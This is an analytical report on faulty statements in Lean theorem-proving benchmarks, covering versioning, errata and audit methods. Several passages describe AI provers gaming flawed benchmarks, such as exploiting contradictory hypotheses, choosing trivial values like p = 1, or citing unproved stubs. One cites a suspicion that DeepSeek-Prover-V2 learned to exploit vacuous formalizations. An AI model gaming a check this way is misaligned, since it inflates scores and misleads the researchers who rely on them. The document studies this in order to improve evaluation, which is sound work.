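*Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) links to the copy of miniF2F that Project Numina published on Hugging Face. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked a copy from the same page and found one certified fault in its 244 statements, so faults of this kind probably had little effect on the paper's miniF2F score.

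### Levels and rankings

False statements lower every prover's score but do not change the ranking. No prover can prove a false statement, so removing them all from a benchmark reduces the number of problems without changing how many each prover solves. On ProofNet, two provers that differ by 10 points on the true statements would differ by about 7 points on the full benchmark.

Repairing faulty statements instead of removing them can change how provers rank. Each repaired statement is a new problem, and one prover may be better at the algebra exercises that make up much of ProofNet while another is better at analysis.

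Weakened statements can change the order even without a repair, if provers differ in how well they find shortcuts. Consider a benchmark with 10% false and 20% weakened statements:

| Prover | Faithful statements solved | Weakened statements solved | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 47% |
| B | 45% | 90% | 49.5% |

Prover B ranks first, although prover A is better at the problems the benchmark is supposed to contain. This could happen if B's training rewarded any proof that Lean accepts and B learned to check for contradictory hypotheses or unusual values such as p = 1.

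It could also happen because B had more attempts. A prover with a 10% chance of solving a weakened statement on each attempt has a 97% chance of solving it in 32 independent attempts. For a faithful statement with a 1% chance per attempt, 32 attempts give only a 28% chance. Additional attempts therefore raise the score on weakened statements first, and they don't help with false statements, which can't be proved.

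It is still unknown whether weakened statements have changed the ranking of real provers. The 20-statement test doesn't show this either way, because it included only unprovable statements. Faulty statements alone are unlikely to explain large gaps between provers, but on a 186-problem test set, a lead of two percentage points is only about four problems, and a few vacuous or trivial statements could produce it.

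The risk is greater when a table combines results from different papers. *OProver* marks the baseline scores it took from elsewhere without measuring them again. If one prover attempted the original ProofNet and another attempted ProofNet#, the difference between their scores would include the effect of the corrections. The weak prover in the earlier example scored 20% before the repair and 15% after it, and in a table that gap would look like a real difference between two provers.

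## How corrections are published and versions recorded

Readers can compare two scores on a benchmark only if they can find out which statements each prover attempted. That depends on how the benchmark's maintainers publish corrections, and maintainers currently do this in four ways. In the table, a commit is a saved state of a repository, with an identifier that anyone can use to retrieve it.

| Practice | Who may correct | Where the change is recorded | Can readers still interpret an old score? |
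|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in place (PutnamBench) | anyone proposes, the maintainers accept | the repository's history | if the paper gives a commit, or at least a date |
| Successor with a new name (ProofNet#, ProofNet-Verified) | the new team | in the differences between the two copies | if the paper gives the exact name |
| Rival copies (miniF2F, the ProofNet ports) | anyone who makes a copy | often nowhere | if the paper names the copy and the commit |
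| Reviewed releases (lean-eval) | anyone proposes, reviewers accept | a revision number for each statement | yes, from the stored result |

### PutnamBench: one name, changing contents

PutnamBench's users report faults on GitHub, and the maintainers edit the current copy. Tsoukalas's forum thread links to David Renshaw's report on 2008 B5 and to a repair that Eric Wieser proposed, so a reader who follows the links can find out what changed and why.

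At first, papers had no version number to cite. In an early README, the introductory file of a repository, Tsoukalas and colleagues labelled the benchmark v0 and planned an official first version after several weeks of discussion. Eight months after the release, Tsoukalas still identified the Lean set by its size, which has kept changing:

| Date | Lean statements | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 640 | |
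| March 2025 | 657 | the 2024 competition and some older problems |
| November 2025 | 660 | 3 problems |
| December 2025 | 672 | the 12 problems of the 2025 competition |

The competition has 12 problems a year, so at least 5 of the 17 additions in March 2025 came from earlier years.

The benchmark's size changes when the maintainers add a problem but not when they correct one. Between December 2025 and August 2026 they accepted 13 more corrections from Logical Intelligence, and the total stayed at 672. Two teams can therefore both report results on 672 statements even though some of the statements differ. This probably happened with the results from Logical Intelligence and those from Li and colleagues.

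With the additions, Tsoukalas and colleagues list 672 statements in Lean on the project page but still 640 in Isabelle, so full scores in the two languages are no longer based on the same problems.

### Different denominators on one leaderboard

In December 2025 Logical Intelligence compared its prover Aleph, which solved 637 of 672 problems (94.8%), with the previous best on the leaderboard, Hilbert, which solved 462 of 660 (70.0%). Researchers at Apple and UC San Diego developed Hilbert. But Aleph was tested on 12 additional problems and 15 corrected statements.

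A fairer comparison uses only the 645 statements that were the same for both provers, assuming nothing else changed. Aleph proved 610 to 622 of these (94.6% to 96.4%), depending on how many of the 12 new problems it solved. Hilbert proved 447 to 462 (69.3% to 71.6%), depending on how many of the 15 faulty statements it had solved. The different versions therefore explain very little of the gap.

Differences between benchmark versions matter much more when two provers have close scores. Suppose prover A solves 470 of 660 statements (71.2%) and, after 12 problems are added, prover B solves 475 of 672 (70.7%). A ranks first by percentage. But if B solved only 2 of the new problems, it solved 473 of the 660 that A attempted, which puts B ahead.

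Now suppose that 5 of those 473 statements were false when A attempted them and the maintainers corrected them before B's run. On the 655 statements that both provers saw in the same form, A leads again by 470 to 468. Working this out requires a list of the problems each prover solved and a list of the corrected statements, because the leaderboard's percentages are not enough.

### New names and rival copies

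A new name avoids this problem because the old statements stay as they were. Poiroux planned a separate "ProofNet 1.1" for this reason, according to the 2024 forum post, but also said it was best to avoid multiple variants of a benchmark. In a thread by Rute (2024), *Lean benchmarks for modern (opaque) LLMs*, Poiroux added that each further version increases the chance that models have trained on the benchmark.

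The name of a corrected version doesn't show what changed. PAug's Hugging Face page for ProofNet# links to a website that compares its statements with earlier ports, but the page doesn't list the corrections. A newer version also may not include the corrections made in an earlier one. ProofNet-Verified is newer than ProofNet# but was probably built from the original statements, so a user who wants every known correction has to compare the two.

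miniF2F has the most copies. Ammanamanchi and colleagues name five widely used versions and observe that papers often leave out which one they used. Even the copy's name may not be enough, since the two states of Kaiyu Yang's port that they checked differ in their certified faults. The two copies of the company Harmonic's version have different splits, so a "miniF2F test score" can refer to different problems even when the statements are identical.

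Three examples from the team's collection show how the copies differ in content:

| Problem | Older copies | Harmonic's copy |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 1983, problem 6 | the inequality | the inequality and when equality occurs |
| Find 2 ⋆ 6, where a ⋆ b means aᵇ + bᵃ | defines ⋆ and claims that 2 ⋆ 6 = 100 | claims that 2⁶ + 6² = 100 |
| IMO 1962, problem 2 | if √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, then −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8 | if √(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2, then −1 ≤ x < 1 − √127/32 |

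Harmonic's version of the 1983 problem is more complete, but its version of the second problem leaves out the step of applying the definition. So a copy with corrections is not always closer to the source.

In the third row, the copies contain two different theorems, and both are true. The extra square root changes the condition from a difference greater than 1/2 to a difference greater than 1/4. The older version already ensures that the difference is positive, because it requires a difference greater than 1/2, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe it as missing that condition. The translators may have started from different English texts.

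### lean-eval: a revision number for every statement

lean-eval, the leaderboard that includes AnnalsChallenge, opened in April 2026. Anyone can propose a problem on GitHub, and accepted problems join a later release after a review.

*Lean Eval* requires every LeanEval problem to have its own small file with a `statement_revision` field, which is 1 in the example for a new problem. The maintainers can also group problems into versioned sets and freeze a set. The earlier instructions had neither feature, so the team added both after the benchmark opened.

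According to LeanEval's *Submit*, the service looks up the current revision itself and copies only the solver's proof files into a clean copy of the problem, so a solver can't choose an older revision or alter the statement. Each stored success includes the exact commit of the benchmark, from which anyone can retrieve the statement that the system proved, according to LeanEval's *lean-eval-leaderboard* (2026).

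Under the rules of April 2026, successes are permanent, so a system that proved a weakened statement would keep the credit after the maintainers repaired it. If the same user then submitted the same system's proof of the repaired statement, the leaderboard would not add a second record. These rules predate the revision numbers, which now make it possible to distinguish a proof of the weakened statement from a proof of the repaired one.

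The Lean leaderboard ranks systems by the number of problems solved, so adding problems never lowers a system's score. But new problems favor recent submissions, since a system that ran in April could not attempt a problem added in September. Comparing systems on one fixed set of problems would avoid this.

### When Lean or Mathlib changes

A benchmark can change even if nobody edits its statements, because their meaning depends on Mathlib's definitions. An update to Lean or Mathlib may stop a statement from compiling, give it a different meaning, or make it easier to prove.

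ProofNet# works with Lean 4.7.0 to 4.16.0-rc2, while lean-eval's stable version now uses Lean 4.35.0. Anyone who wants to run ProofNet# on a current version may first have to port it again, which would create another copy. Another port, *ProofNet-lean4* by the account rahul3613, has only one version in Lean's package registry, but the registry lists three different commits for Lean 4.16 to 4.20 alone, so a paper that cites the port by name and version does not identify the commit.

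Adapting a statement to a newer library can change its meaning, as happened with ProofNet's exercise on perfect sets. The original had a trivial proof because every closed set satisfied its handwritten condition on cluster points. ProofNet# replaced that condition with Mathlib's `Perfect`, which someone updating the file could mistake for a change of notation.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that in Lean, one has to prove two definitions equivalent before substituting one for the other. Here, an attempt at such a proof would have failed and exposed the fault. A set consisting of a single real number satisfies the old condition, but it isn't perfect because it has no other points near that number.

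The exercise's difficulty also depends on the library. Mathlib now contains a version of the theorem, so a prover can cite it and finish the exercise in a few more lines. With an older Mathlib that lacked this theorem, the prover would have had to prove it. A higher score on the same statements may therefore reflect a better library as well as a better prover.

lean-eval does not fully solve this problem either. It supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib, and automatically checks that every statement compiles with both. It doesn't compare what the statements mean in the two versions, so a changed definition could go unnoticed. The stored results do record which version a solver used.

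### Should maintainers freeze a benchmark?

One view is that maintainers should correct mistakes as soon as anyone finds them, even if this invalidates old scores. A faulty statement doesn't measure what it should. Freezing it may not keep scores comparable anyway, because updates to Lean and Mathlib change how hard the problems are.

That second argument holds only if evaluators keep updating Lean and Mathlib. If they run frozen statements with the versions that the statements were written for, the task stays the same. However, every Lean version on ProofNet#'s list predates 4.20.0, the release that fixed the `apply?` bug, so evaluators who use one of them need a separate check of the proofs.

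Library updates are also a reason to record versions more carefully. If the library and some statements change at the same time without a record, readers can't tell which change raised a score.

The main argument for freezing a benchmark is that provers should face the same problems. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published Lean versions of that year's problems and argued that AI developers who didn't use a common version would deserve criticism for evading comparison. He would accept another version if the developers coordinated on it and followed conventions agreed in public beforehand. His argument supports using a shared version, but that version could still be corrected later.

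Freezing a benchmark with its mistakes would preserve their effects on scores. False statements limit the highest possible score without changing how provers rank, though weakened statements can change the ranking. If all 28 statements that Aleph helped correct had been false and the maintainers had left them unchanged, a perfect prover could have proved at most 644 of the 672 statements, or 95.8%.

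A numbered release with published errata would keep most of the advantages of both approaches. It could work like this:

1. The maintainers publish release 1.0 with fixed statements and fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib.
2. When someone finds a fault, they add the old text, the corrected text and the date to a public list, but leave release 1.0 unchanged.
3. From time to time, they apply all the corrections together and publish the result as release 1.1.
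4. Prover papers give the release number and the names of the solved problems.

Readers could then exclude the faulty statements and recalculate any old score, as in the comparison of Aleph and Hilbert, without rerunning the prover.

Updating an old score to release 1.1 would take more work. Lean can recheck the old proofs against the corrected statements. For example, a proof that chooses p = 1 in the exercise on groups of order 312 would fail. But if the prover failed on a false statement, it would have to be run again on the corrected one.

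Rechecking also requires someone to have kept the proofs. PutnamBench's maintainers ask people not to publish theirs, so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from rechecking old results. lean-eval keeps an encrypted archive of every submission made through its current service, so it could recheck old proofs after a correction. It publishes accepted proofs after two months if the submitter chose that option, which is the only one available for public repositories.

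Keeping an errata list would add some work for maintainers, but little compared with finding the faults. For benchmarks that people use to compare provers over several years, keeping one is better than freezing the benchmark without a list or correcting it without version numbers.

### The release standards proposed in 2026

Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose several standards for new benchmarks. Four of them are rules about how to write and publish the Lean files:

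| Standard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry` | citing the unproved theorem as if it had a proof | any fault in the statement |
| `autoImplicit` off | undeclared names, such as z in a ProverBench problem | a wrong but declared name, such as P instead of Q in PutnamBench's 1963 A6 |
| No axioms | contradictory axioms, as in ProverBench | contradictory hypotheses, as in FormalMATH's `algebra_56552` |
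| Pinned versions of Lean and Mathlib | changes of meaning or difficulty through updates | any fault that was there at the release |

The first rule protects the evaluation rather than the statement. If a file contains a theorem with `sorry` as its proof, later code can cite that theorem, so a prover could "prove" the same claim under another name by citing the original. With `proof_wanted`, Lean type-checks the statement but does not make it available to later code.

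This is a useful precaution, but a strict evaluation already catches the trick, because Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and that list includes `sorry`. lean-eval still uses `sorry` in its problem files and checks submissions with a separate program, comparator.

The team also writes that `proof_wanted` prevents the use of `native_decide`, a command that trusts compiled code in addition to the kernel, but this is true only while the statement has no proof. Once a prover turns the statement into a theorem and tries to prove it, the evaluation software has to forbid the command.

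The rule against axioms would have had the largest measurable effect, since axioms in ProverBench account for half of the 398 certified faults. Turning `autoImplicit` off takes just as little effort and would have exposed the few PutnamBench faults that Wieser found.

A benchmark's README can state its Lean and Mathlib versions in one line, but when Yu announced FormalMATH, Wieser had to ask which versions it was for.

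None of the four rules requires checking a statement against its source. The ProofNet statement about groups of order 312 declares all its names and uses no axioms, so it would satisfy the rules once its makers replaced `sorry` and pinned the versions. A prover could still choose p = 1. The team's other recommendations include automated checks for arithmetic hazards and a language-model review for missing requirements. Of these, only the review could catch this fault, but it would also produce the many false alarms described earlier.

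## Benchmark size against human review of every statement

A person needs minutes or hours to compare a formal statement with its source, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between building a large benchmark and having people check every statement closely.

### Eight audited benchmarks

| Benchmark | Statements | Who wrote them | Review before the audit | What the audit counted | Result |
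|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnnalsChallenge | 50 | specialists | detailed human review | mistakes found by AI models and confirmed by people | 11 (22%), fixed before release |
| CombiBench | 100 | six graduate students | at least two reviewers each | faults certified by static checkers | 1 |
| ProverBench | 325 | probably language models | none described | faults certified by static checkers | 208, including 199 axioms |
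| ProofNet | 371 | people | its makers | unfaithful statements | 204 of 367 (56%) |
| miniF2F | 488 | people | its makers | formal statements with an error | about 40% |
| PutnamBench | 672 | mostly students | a second reader | corrections prompted by one prover | 28 (4.2%) |
| Formal Conjectures | 3,604 | volunteers, often with AI tools | expert review of each | unfaithful statements in a random sample | 14 of 100 |
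| FormalMATH | 5,560 | language models | AI judges, attempted disproof, 12 experts | faults certified by static checkers | 141 (2.5%) |

The last column can't be used to rank the benchmarks, because the audits counted different things. For miniF2F alone, Ospanov and colleagues reported an error in about 40% of the formal statements but classed only 3% as unprovable. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and put the share of mismatched statements in the test set at 15.2%. Their figure is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate from expert annotation, though the two methods may have flagged different statements.

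The measured error rate depends just as much on how strictly statements are compared with their sources. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing whole documents, rechecked 300 statements from an existing benchmark, where 150 were labelled consistent with their sources and 150 inconsistent. It allowed a formal statement to differ from its source text only by conversions that a reader can see at a glance. Under this rule, 56 of the 150 consistent statements became inconsistent, and the error rate rose from 50% to 69% with no change to the statements themselves.

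### Does curation matter more than size?

*Ground False* applied its ProofNet process to six other benchmarks and found that the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%. The abstract concludes that quality depends mainly on curation, meaning how a benchmark's makers select, write and check its statements. It does not name the six benchmarks, so the range can't show whether the better ones were also smaller.

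The static checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues allow a rough test, because they applied the same procedure to five benchmarks of very different sizes. Leaving out axioms, they certified these numbers of faults per 100 statements:

| Benchmark | Statements | Certified faults per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CombiBench | 100 | 1.0 |
| miniF2F (Yang's current port) | 488 | 1.2 |
| ProofNet | 371 | 1.3 |
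| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 2.5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 2.8 |

FormalMATH is 17 times as large as ProverBench but has a similar fault rate. The three benchmarks written by people have the lowest rates, which fits the claim about curation, but the evidence is weak. CombiBench's rate comes from a single fault, and the checkers work best on arithmetic, so ProofNet has a low rate even though more than half of its statements are unfaithful.

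Comparisons within one benchmark are more convincing because they hold size and subject roughly constant. Yang's port of miniF2F had 488 statements both before and after a round of repairs, and its certified faults fell from 13 to 6. In FormalMATH, experts rejected 28% of the statements that had passed every automatic filter. More checking improved the statements in both cases.

Small size doesn't guarantee quality either, as ProofNet and AnnalsChallenge show. The claim in *Ground False* therefore seems right, but larger benchmarks are harder to curate. PutnamBench's team spent about 35 minutes on each statement, including the second reader's check. At that rate, 5,560 statements would take one person more than 3,200 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work. A team without that much time has to give each statement less attention or write fewer statements.

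### What a larger benchmark buys

A larger benchmark can cover more subjects, but only if its makers spread the problems across them. According to the source list in the paper by Yu and colleagues, 5,089 of FormalMATH's 5,560 statements come from olympiad collections and only 471 from undergraduate ones. One of the undergraduate collections, a set of analysis exercises, contributed 46. If a prover solves half of those 46, the result is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the benchmark's overall size doesn't help a researcher measure how well the prover does analysis.

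The clearest benefit of a larger benchmark is a smaller sampling error, the error from including only some of the problems its makers could have chosen. If a prover solves a fraction p of n statements, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so quadrupling the number of statements halves the margin for the same p.

More statements can't remove a systematic error, because the same process produces the same share of faults in the new ones. As an illustration, consider a prover that solves 50% of faithful statements, and two invented benchmarks:

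| | Large benchmark | Small benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 5,560 | 500 |
| False statements | 10% | none |
| Expected score | 45% | 50% |
| Sampling margin | ±1.3 points | ±4.4 points |
| Error from false statements | −5 points | none |

The large benchmark's interval is narrow, from about 43.7% to 46.3%, but it excludes the true value of 50%. The typical error, combining sampling error and bias, is about 5 points on the large benchmark and 2.2 points on the small one. About 100 faithful statements would measure this prover's success rate as accurately as the large benchmark's 5,560.

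The large benchmark can still be better for ranking provers. Suppose a second prover solves 53% of faithful statements. On the large benchmark, false statements reduce the gap from 3 points to 2.7, which is still almost three times the standard error of the difference. On the small benchmark, the gap is 3 points and the standard error is about 3.2, so the two provers could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Weakened statements can favor one prover over another, and if this makes the ranking wrong, a larger benchmark would only make it look more certain.

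### Estimating the errors that remain

A team can estimate how many statements are wrong by carefully reading a random sample instead of all of them. The numbers in the next two examples are again illustrative.

If readers find 5 errors in a random sample of 100 statements, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 11.3%. For a benchmark of 5,560 statements, that is about 90 to 630 errors. Finding 20 errors in a sample of 400 gives the same estimate but narrows the interval to about 3% to 8%. Even a sample of 100 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 3%. The interval accounts only for chance in which statements are sampled, so if readers miss a quarter of the errors in the sample, the estimate is too low however large the sample is.

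Two readers who check the same statements separately can estimate how much they miss. Suppose the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reader found 20 of the first reader's 40, which suggests that this reader catches about half of all errors. The 30 errors would then be half of the total:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the readers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen.

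The calculation assumes that an error missed by one reader is no harder for the other to see. If the readers share blind spots, the estimate is too low. For example, if the benchmark also has 30 errors in natural-number subtraction and neither reader knows Lean's rule for it, neither will find them, and the estimate will stay at 60 although the true total is 90.

In one case in *Beyond Compilation*, a majority of the human reviewers accepted a formal statement about a series of real numbers that used Mathlib's `HasSum`. `HasSum` requires a real series to have the same sum in whatever order its terms are added, which excludes series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... The source did not exclude such series, so the formal statement was weaker. A later check in Lean revealed the error.

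#### Sampling some groups more heavily

Readers can also divide the statements into groups, sample each group, and weight the results by group size. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* used this method to estimate that 43% of statements were faithful, after a program had sorted the proved statements by form. All 6 sampled true arithmetic identities were faithful, but none of the 6 sampled statements that merely asserted a true side fact or the existence of a number were. Arithmetic identities made up 40.1% of the set, so they account for nearly all of the 43%.

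Estimates from samples of 6 are imprecise. A result of 6 out of 6 is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%, and at that rate the arithmetic identities would contribute only 22 points to the estimate.

*MathlibLemma* (2026) presents a benchmark of newly generated lemmas, which have no existing proofs, and concentrates expert time on the doubtful ones. Experts examined a sample of the lemmas that AI models had failed to prove, and proved 78% of the sample. This doesn't mean that 22% of the benchmark is false, because the sample left out every lemma that a model had proved, and the experts may have failed to prove some true ones. For example, if models had proved 60% of a benchmark and 22% of the rest were false, about 9% of the whole benchmark would be false.

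### Checklists, second formalizations and AI screening

A checklist is the aid that takes the least effort, and it helps most with hazards that readers already know. In the ProverBench discussion started by Rute, Joseph Myers described the rule he uses for IMO problems. If a hypothesis contains a function with a restricted domain, such as division, he adds a hypothesis that the input is allowed. If the conclusion contains such a function, the prover must also show that the input is allowed. Myers permits exceptions where this is sufficiently obvious.

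The rule also keeps Lean's conventions from making a problem artificially harder. Deming Xu gave the example of a miniF2F problem that asks for x in this equation:

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53

The answer is also 3/4 in Lean, but a prover first has to rule out values such as x = −3, where the left side is undefined in ordinary mathematics but equals 8/3 in Lean. Adding a hypothesis that the denominators are nonzero would remove this step. But a checklist about domains would not help a reader notice that the p in "Sylow p-subgroup" must be prime.

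A second option is to have two people formalize each problem independently and then try to prove their versions equivalent. Writers working from the source have to decide on every hypothesis, while a reviewer reading an existing statement may accept what is already there. The method roughly doubles the writing work and misses errors that both writers make, including errors they copy from the source. The automatic comparison tool in *SemantEq* also failed to confirm about a fifth of equivalent pairs, and a person would have to settle those cases.

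AI screening saves more time, because people read only the statements that the models reject, but it can miss errors. In the batch of 59 formalizations in *Beyond Compilation*, the AI judges accepted 46 and rejected 13. A majority of the human reviewers judged 12 of the 59 unfaithful. The AI judges had rejected 10 of these and accepted 2, so people who read only the rejected statements would have missed one error in six.

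The miss rate relevant to a benchmark was higher than that, because six of the 10 errors the judges caught were in formalizations that didn't compile, which Lean would have rejected anyway. Among the formalizations that compiled, the judges caught 4 errors and missed 2, or 3 if the `HasSum` statement counts as unfaithful. These numbers are too small for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a team should also read a random sample of the statements its screen accepts, to estimate how many errors the screen misses.

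### What a proof of every statement can and cannot reveal

As with PutnamBench, proving every statement rules out false ones but doesn't show that the statements are faithful. *ProofGate* reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 635 released miniF2F proofs from two provers, although the similarity score flagged 15.2% of the test statements as mismatched.

One reason is that some statements are vacuous. A miniF2F problem gives (⁴√11)³ˣ⁻³ = 1/5 and asks for another power of ⁴√11. One Lean version writes the fourth root as `11 ^ (1 / 4)`, where `1 / 4` is natural-number division and evaluates to 0. The root therefore becomes 1, and the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5. In Rute's thread, Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had proved this statement by deriving a contradiction from the hypothesis.

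The same convention gave a statement the wrong meaning in a number theory project. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes an inequality that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved very quickly. Another participant later pointed out that Lean had interpreted n^(3/2) as n¹. Tao took the blame for not checking an AI-written formalization carefully enough.

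Even a proof that follows the source can leave a fault hidden. In *Hard proof-based auto-formalization benchmark*, a thread started by Rute (2025), Bolton Bailey proposed a theorem from his own paper. Under the theorem, there is a number k such that, for every neural network of a certain kind, a distance between two probability distributions is at least k times a given expression. Zhu proved it by choosing k = 0, which works because a distance is never negative. The paper had also left out the condition that k must be positive, and neither its reviewers nor Bailey's advisor had noticed.

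Bailey pointed out that formalizing the whole proof wouldn't have exposed the fault, because he would have used the positive k from his paper and Lean would have accepted the proof. To find a weakened statement, someone has to look for a proof that is easier than the intended one.

### The case for publishing complete proofs

In *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025) argue that every new theorem-proving benchmark should contain the statement and proof of each problem in both ordinary and formal language.

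Yousefzadeh and Cao first argue that writing proofs would improve a benchmark's quality. miniF2F came out in 2021, and in April 2025 another team reported five more errors in it. Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate that one person who knows Lean could have proved the whole benchmark in several months and would have found the unprovable statements while doing so. They overstate this when they write that proofs ensure that all theorems are "provable and correct", because a proof would not have exposed the error in Bailey's theorem.

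Proofs would also help researchers who don't know Lean understand why a prover fails. Kimina-Prover's failed attempt at a problem from the 1985 IMO was 3 lines long. A researcher couldn't tell how far the attempt was from a solution without the handwritten proof, which has more than 1,200 lines. Researchers also waste effort when proofs are hidden. An outsider would have had to run Kimina-Prover for about two weeks on several graphics processors to find out which 10 PutnamBench problems it had solved.

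Published proofs also let outsiders check a prover's successes. When Xin announced the prover from *DeepSeek-Prover* (2024) on the Lean forum, Kim Morrison found a mismatched statement among the paper's examples within 11 minutes. The statement used Lean's natural-number square root, which rounds down, instead of the ordinary square root, and this made a trivial proof possible. By contrast, *ProofGate* found that the "released proofs" of Goedel-Prover-V2 for miniF2F were only the original statements with `sorry` in place of proofs, so nobody could check the prover's results.

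#### The leakage objection

The main objection to publishing proofs is that AI developers train their models on public text, so a prover may succeed by reproducing a solution from its training data. PutnamBench's maintainers keep proofs private for this reason.

Yousefzadeh and Cao reply that models have trouble reproducing long proofs even after training on them. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on miniF2F's validation set, but the model solved only 64% of that set with 32 attempts per problem. Yousefzadeh and Cao concede that nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the training data included a proof of every problem. Their argument also dates from July 2025, and provers have become much stronger since. More importantly, a leak can distort a score even if the model has memorized only a few key lemmas.

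Yousefzadeh and Cao compare this with ImageNet, a collection of labelled images whose public labels did not stop progress in computer vision. The comparison works for researchers who control their training data and keep test problems out, but not for models trained on large parts of the internet, whose developers may include the proofs without noticing. Yousefzadeh and Cao expect more developers to publish their training data, which would let outsiders check for leaks, but a benchmark maker can't rely on developers doing so.

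Poiroux published ProofNet# only on Hugging Face to limit contamination. In Rute's ProverBench thread, Eric Wieser told him that the Lean community was unlikely to check the statements, and even less likely to correct them, unless they were on GitHub. Poiroux agreed that a GitHub repository would probably be better.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the statements where people will read them and keep the proofs private. *LiveLeanTriathlon*, the public repository of a benchmark with 110 entries, leaves out the informal and formal proofs but offers the full version on request. The makers can still use the private proofs to rule out false statements and recheck corrected ones. Researchers who want to study the proofs have to ask for them, but that is easier than writing them again.

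AI provers can now write many of these proofs for competition problems. But if a prover can prove every statement in a benchmark before release, the benchmark is already too easy for that prover. For the hardest benchmarks, people still have to write at least some of the proofs or release the statements without them, as in Formal Conjectures for open problems.

### Wrong statements in training data

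Developers need far more statements for training than for testing. *Lean Workbook* (Ying, 2024) describes two sets of problems translated into Lean, one of 57,000 and one of 83,000, of which about 5,000 had proofs. At 10 minutes per statement, checking the larger set would take one person almost 14,000 hours.

In the discussion of Rute's proposed benchmark, Joe Zhou suggested that test data should get more review and manual validation, while training data could come from a more automated process that tolerates more errors. Rute wanted people to check every test problem three times and thought that 100 problems per difficulty level, or even fewer, would be enough.

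This tolerance is reasonable when developers train a prover by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts. A false statement never produces a reward, so it wastes computing time but doesn't reinforce errors. A proof of a weakened statement is still valid, and the prover may learn a useful technique from it. Both faults would change the score if the statements were used as a test.

Vacuous statements are more dangerous. Zhu suspected that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had learned during training to recognize and exploit faulty formalizations, citing its proof of the problem about ⁴√11. One proof doesn't establish this, since simplifying the hypothesis is a natural first step and immediately reveals the contradiction. But the concern is plausible, because training on many contradictory hypotheses would reward a prover for looking for them, and that habit would raise its score on a benchmark with the same kind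 of fault.

Developers who train an autoformalization model have less reason to tolerate wrong statements. The model learns to imitate each pair of an English problem and a Lean statement, so a wrong statement trains it to translate incorrectly. If the errors are systematic, as with natural-number division, more data of the same kind will reinforce them.

Automatic filters can remove some of the worst statements before training. Rute recalled that the original DeepSeek-Prover paper described tests for false statements and contradictory hypotheses, and was surprised that DeepSeek did not seem to have used them on ProverBench.
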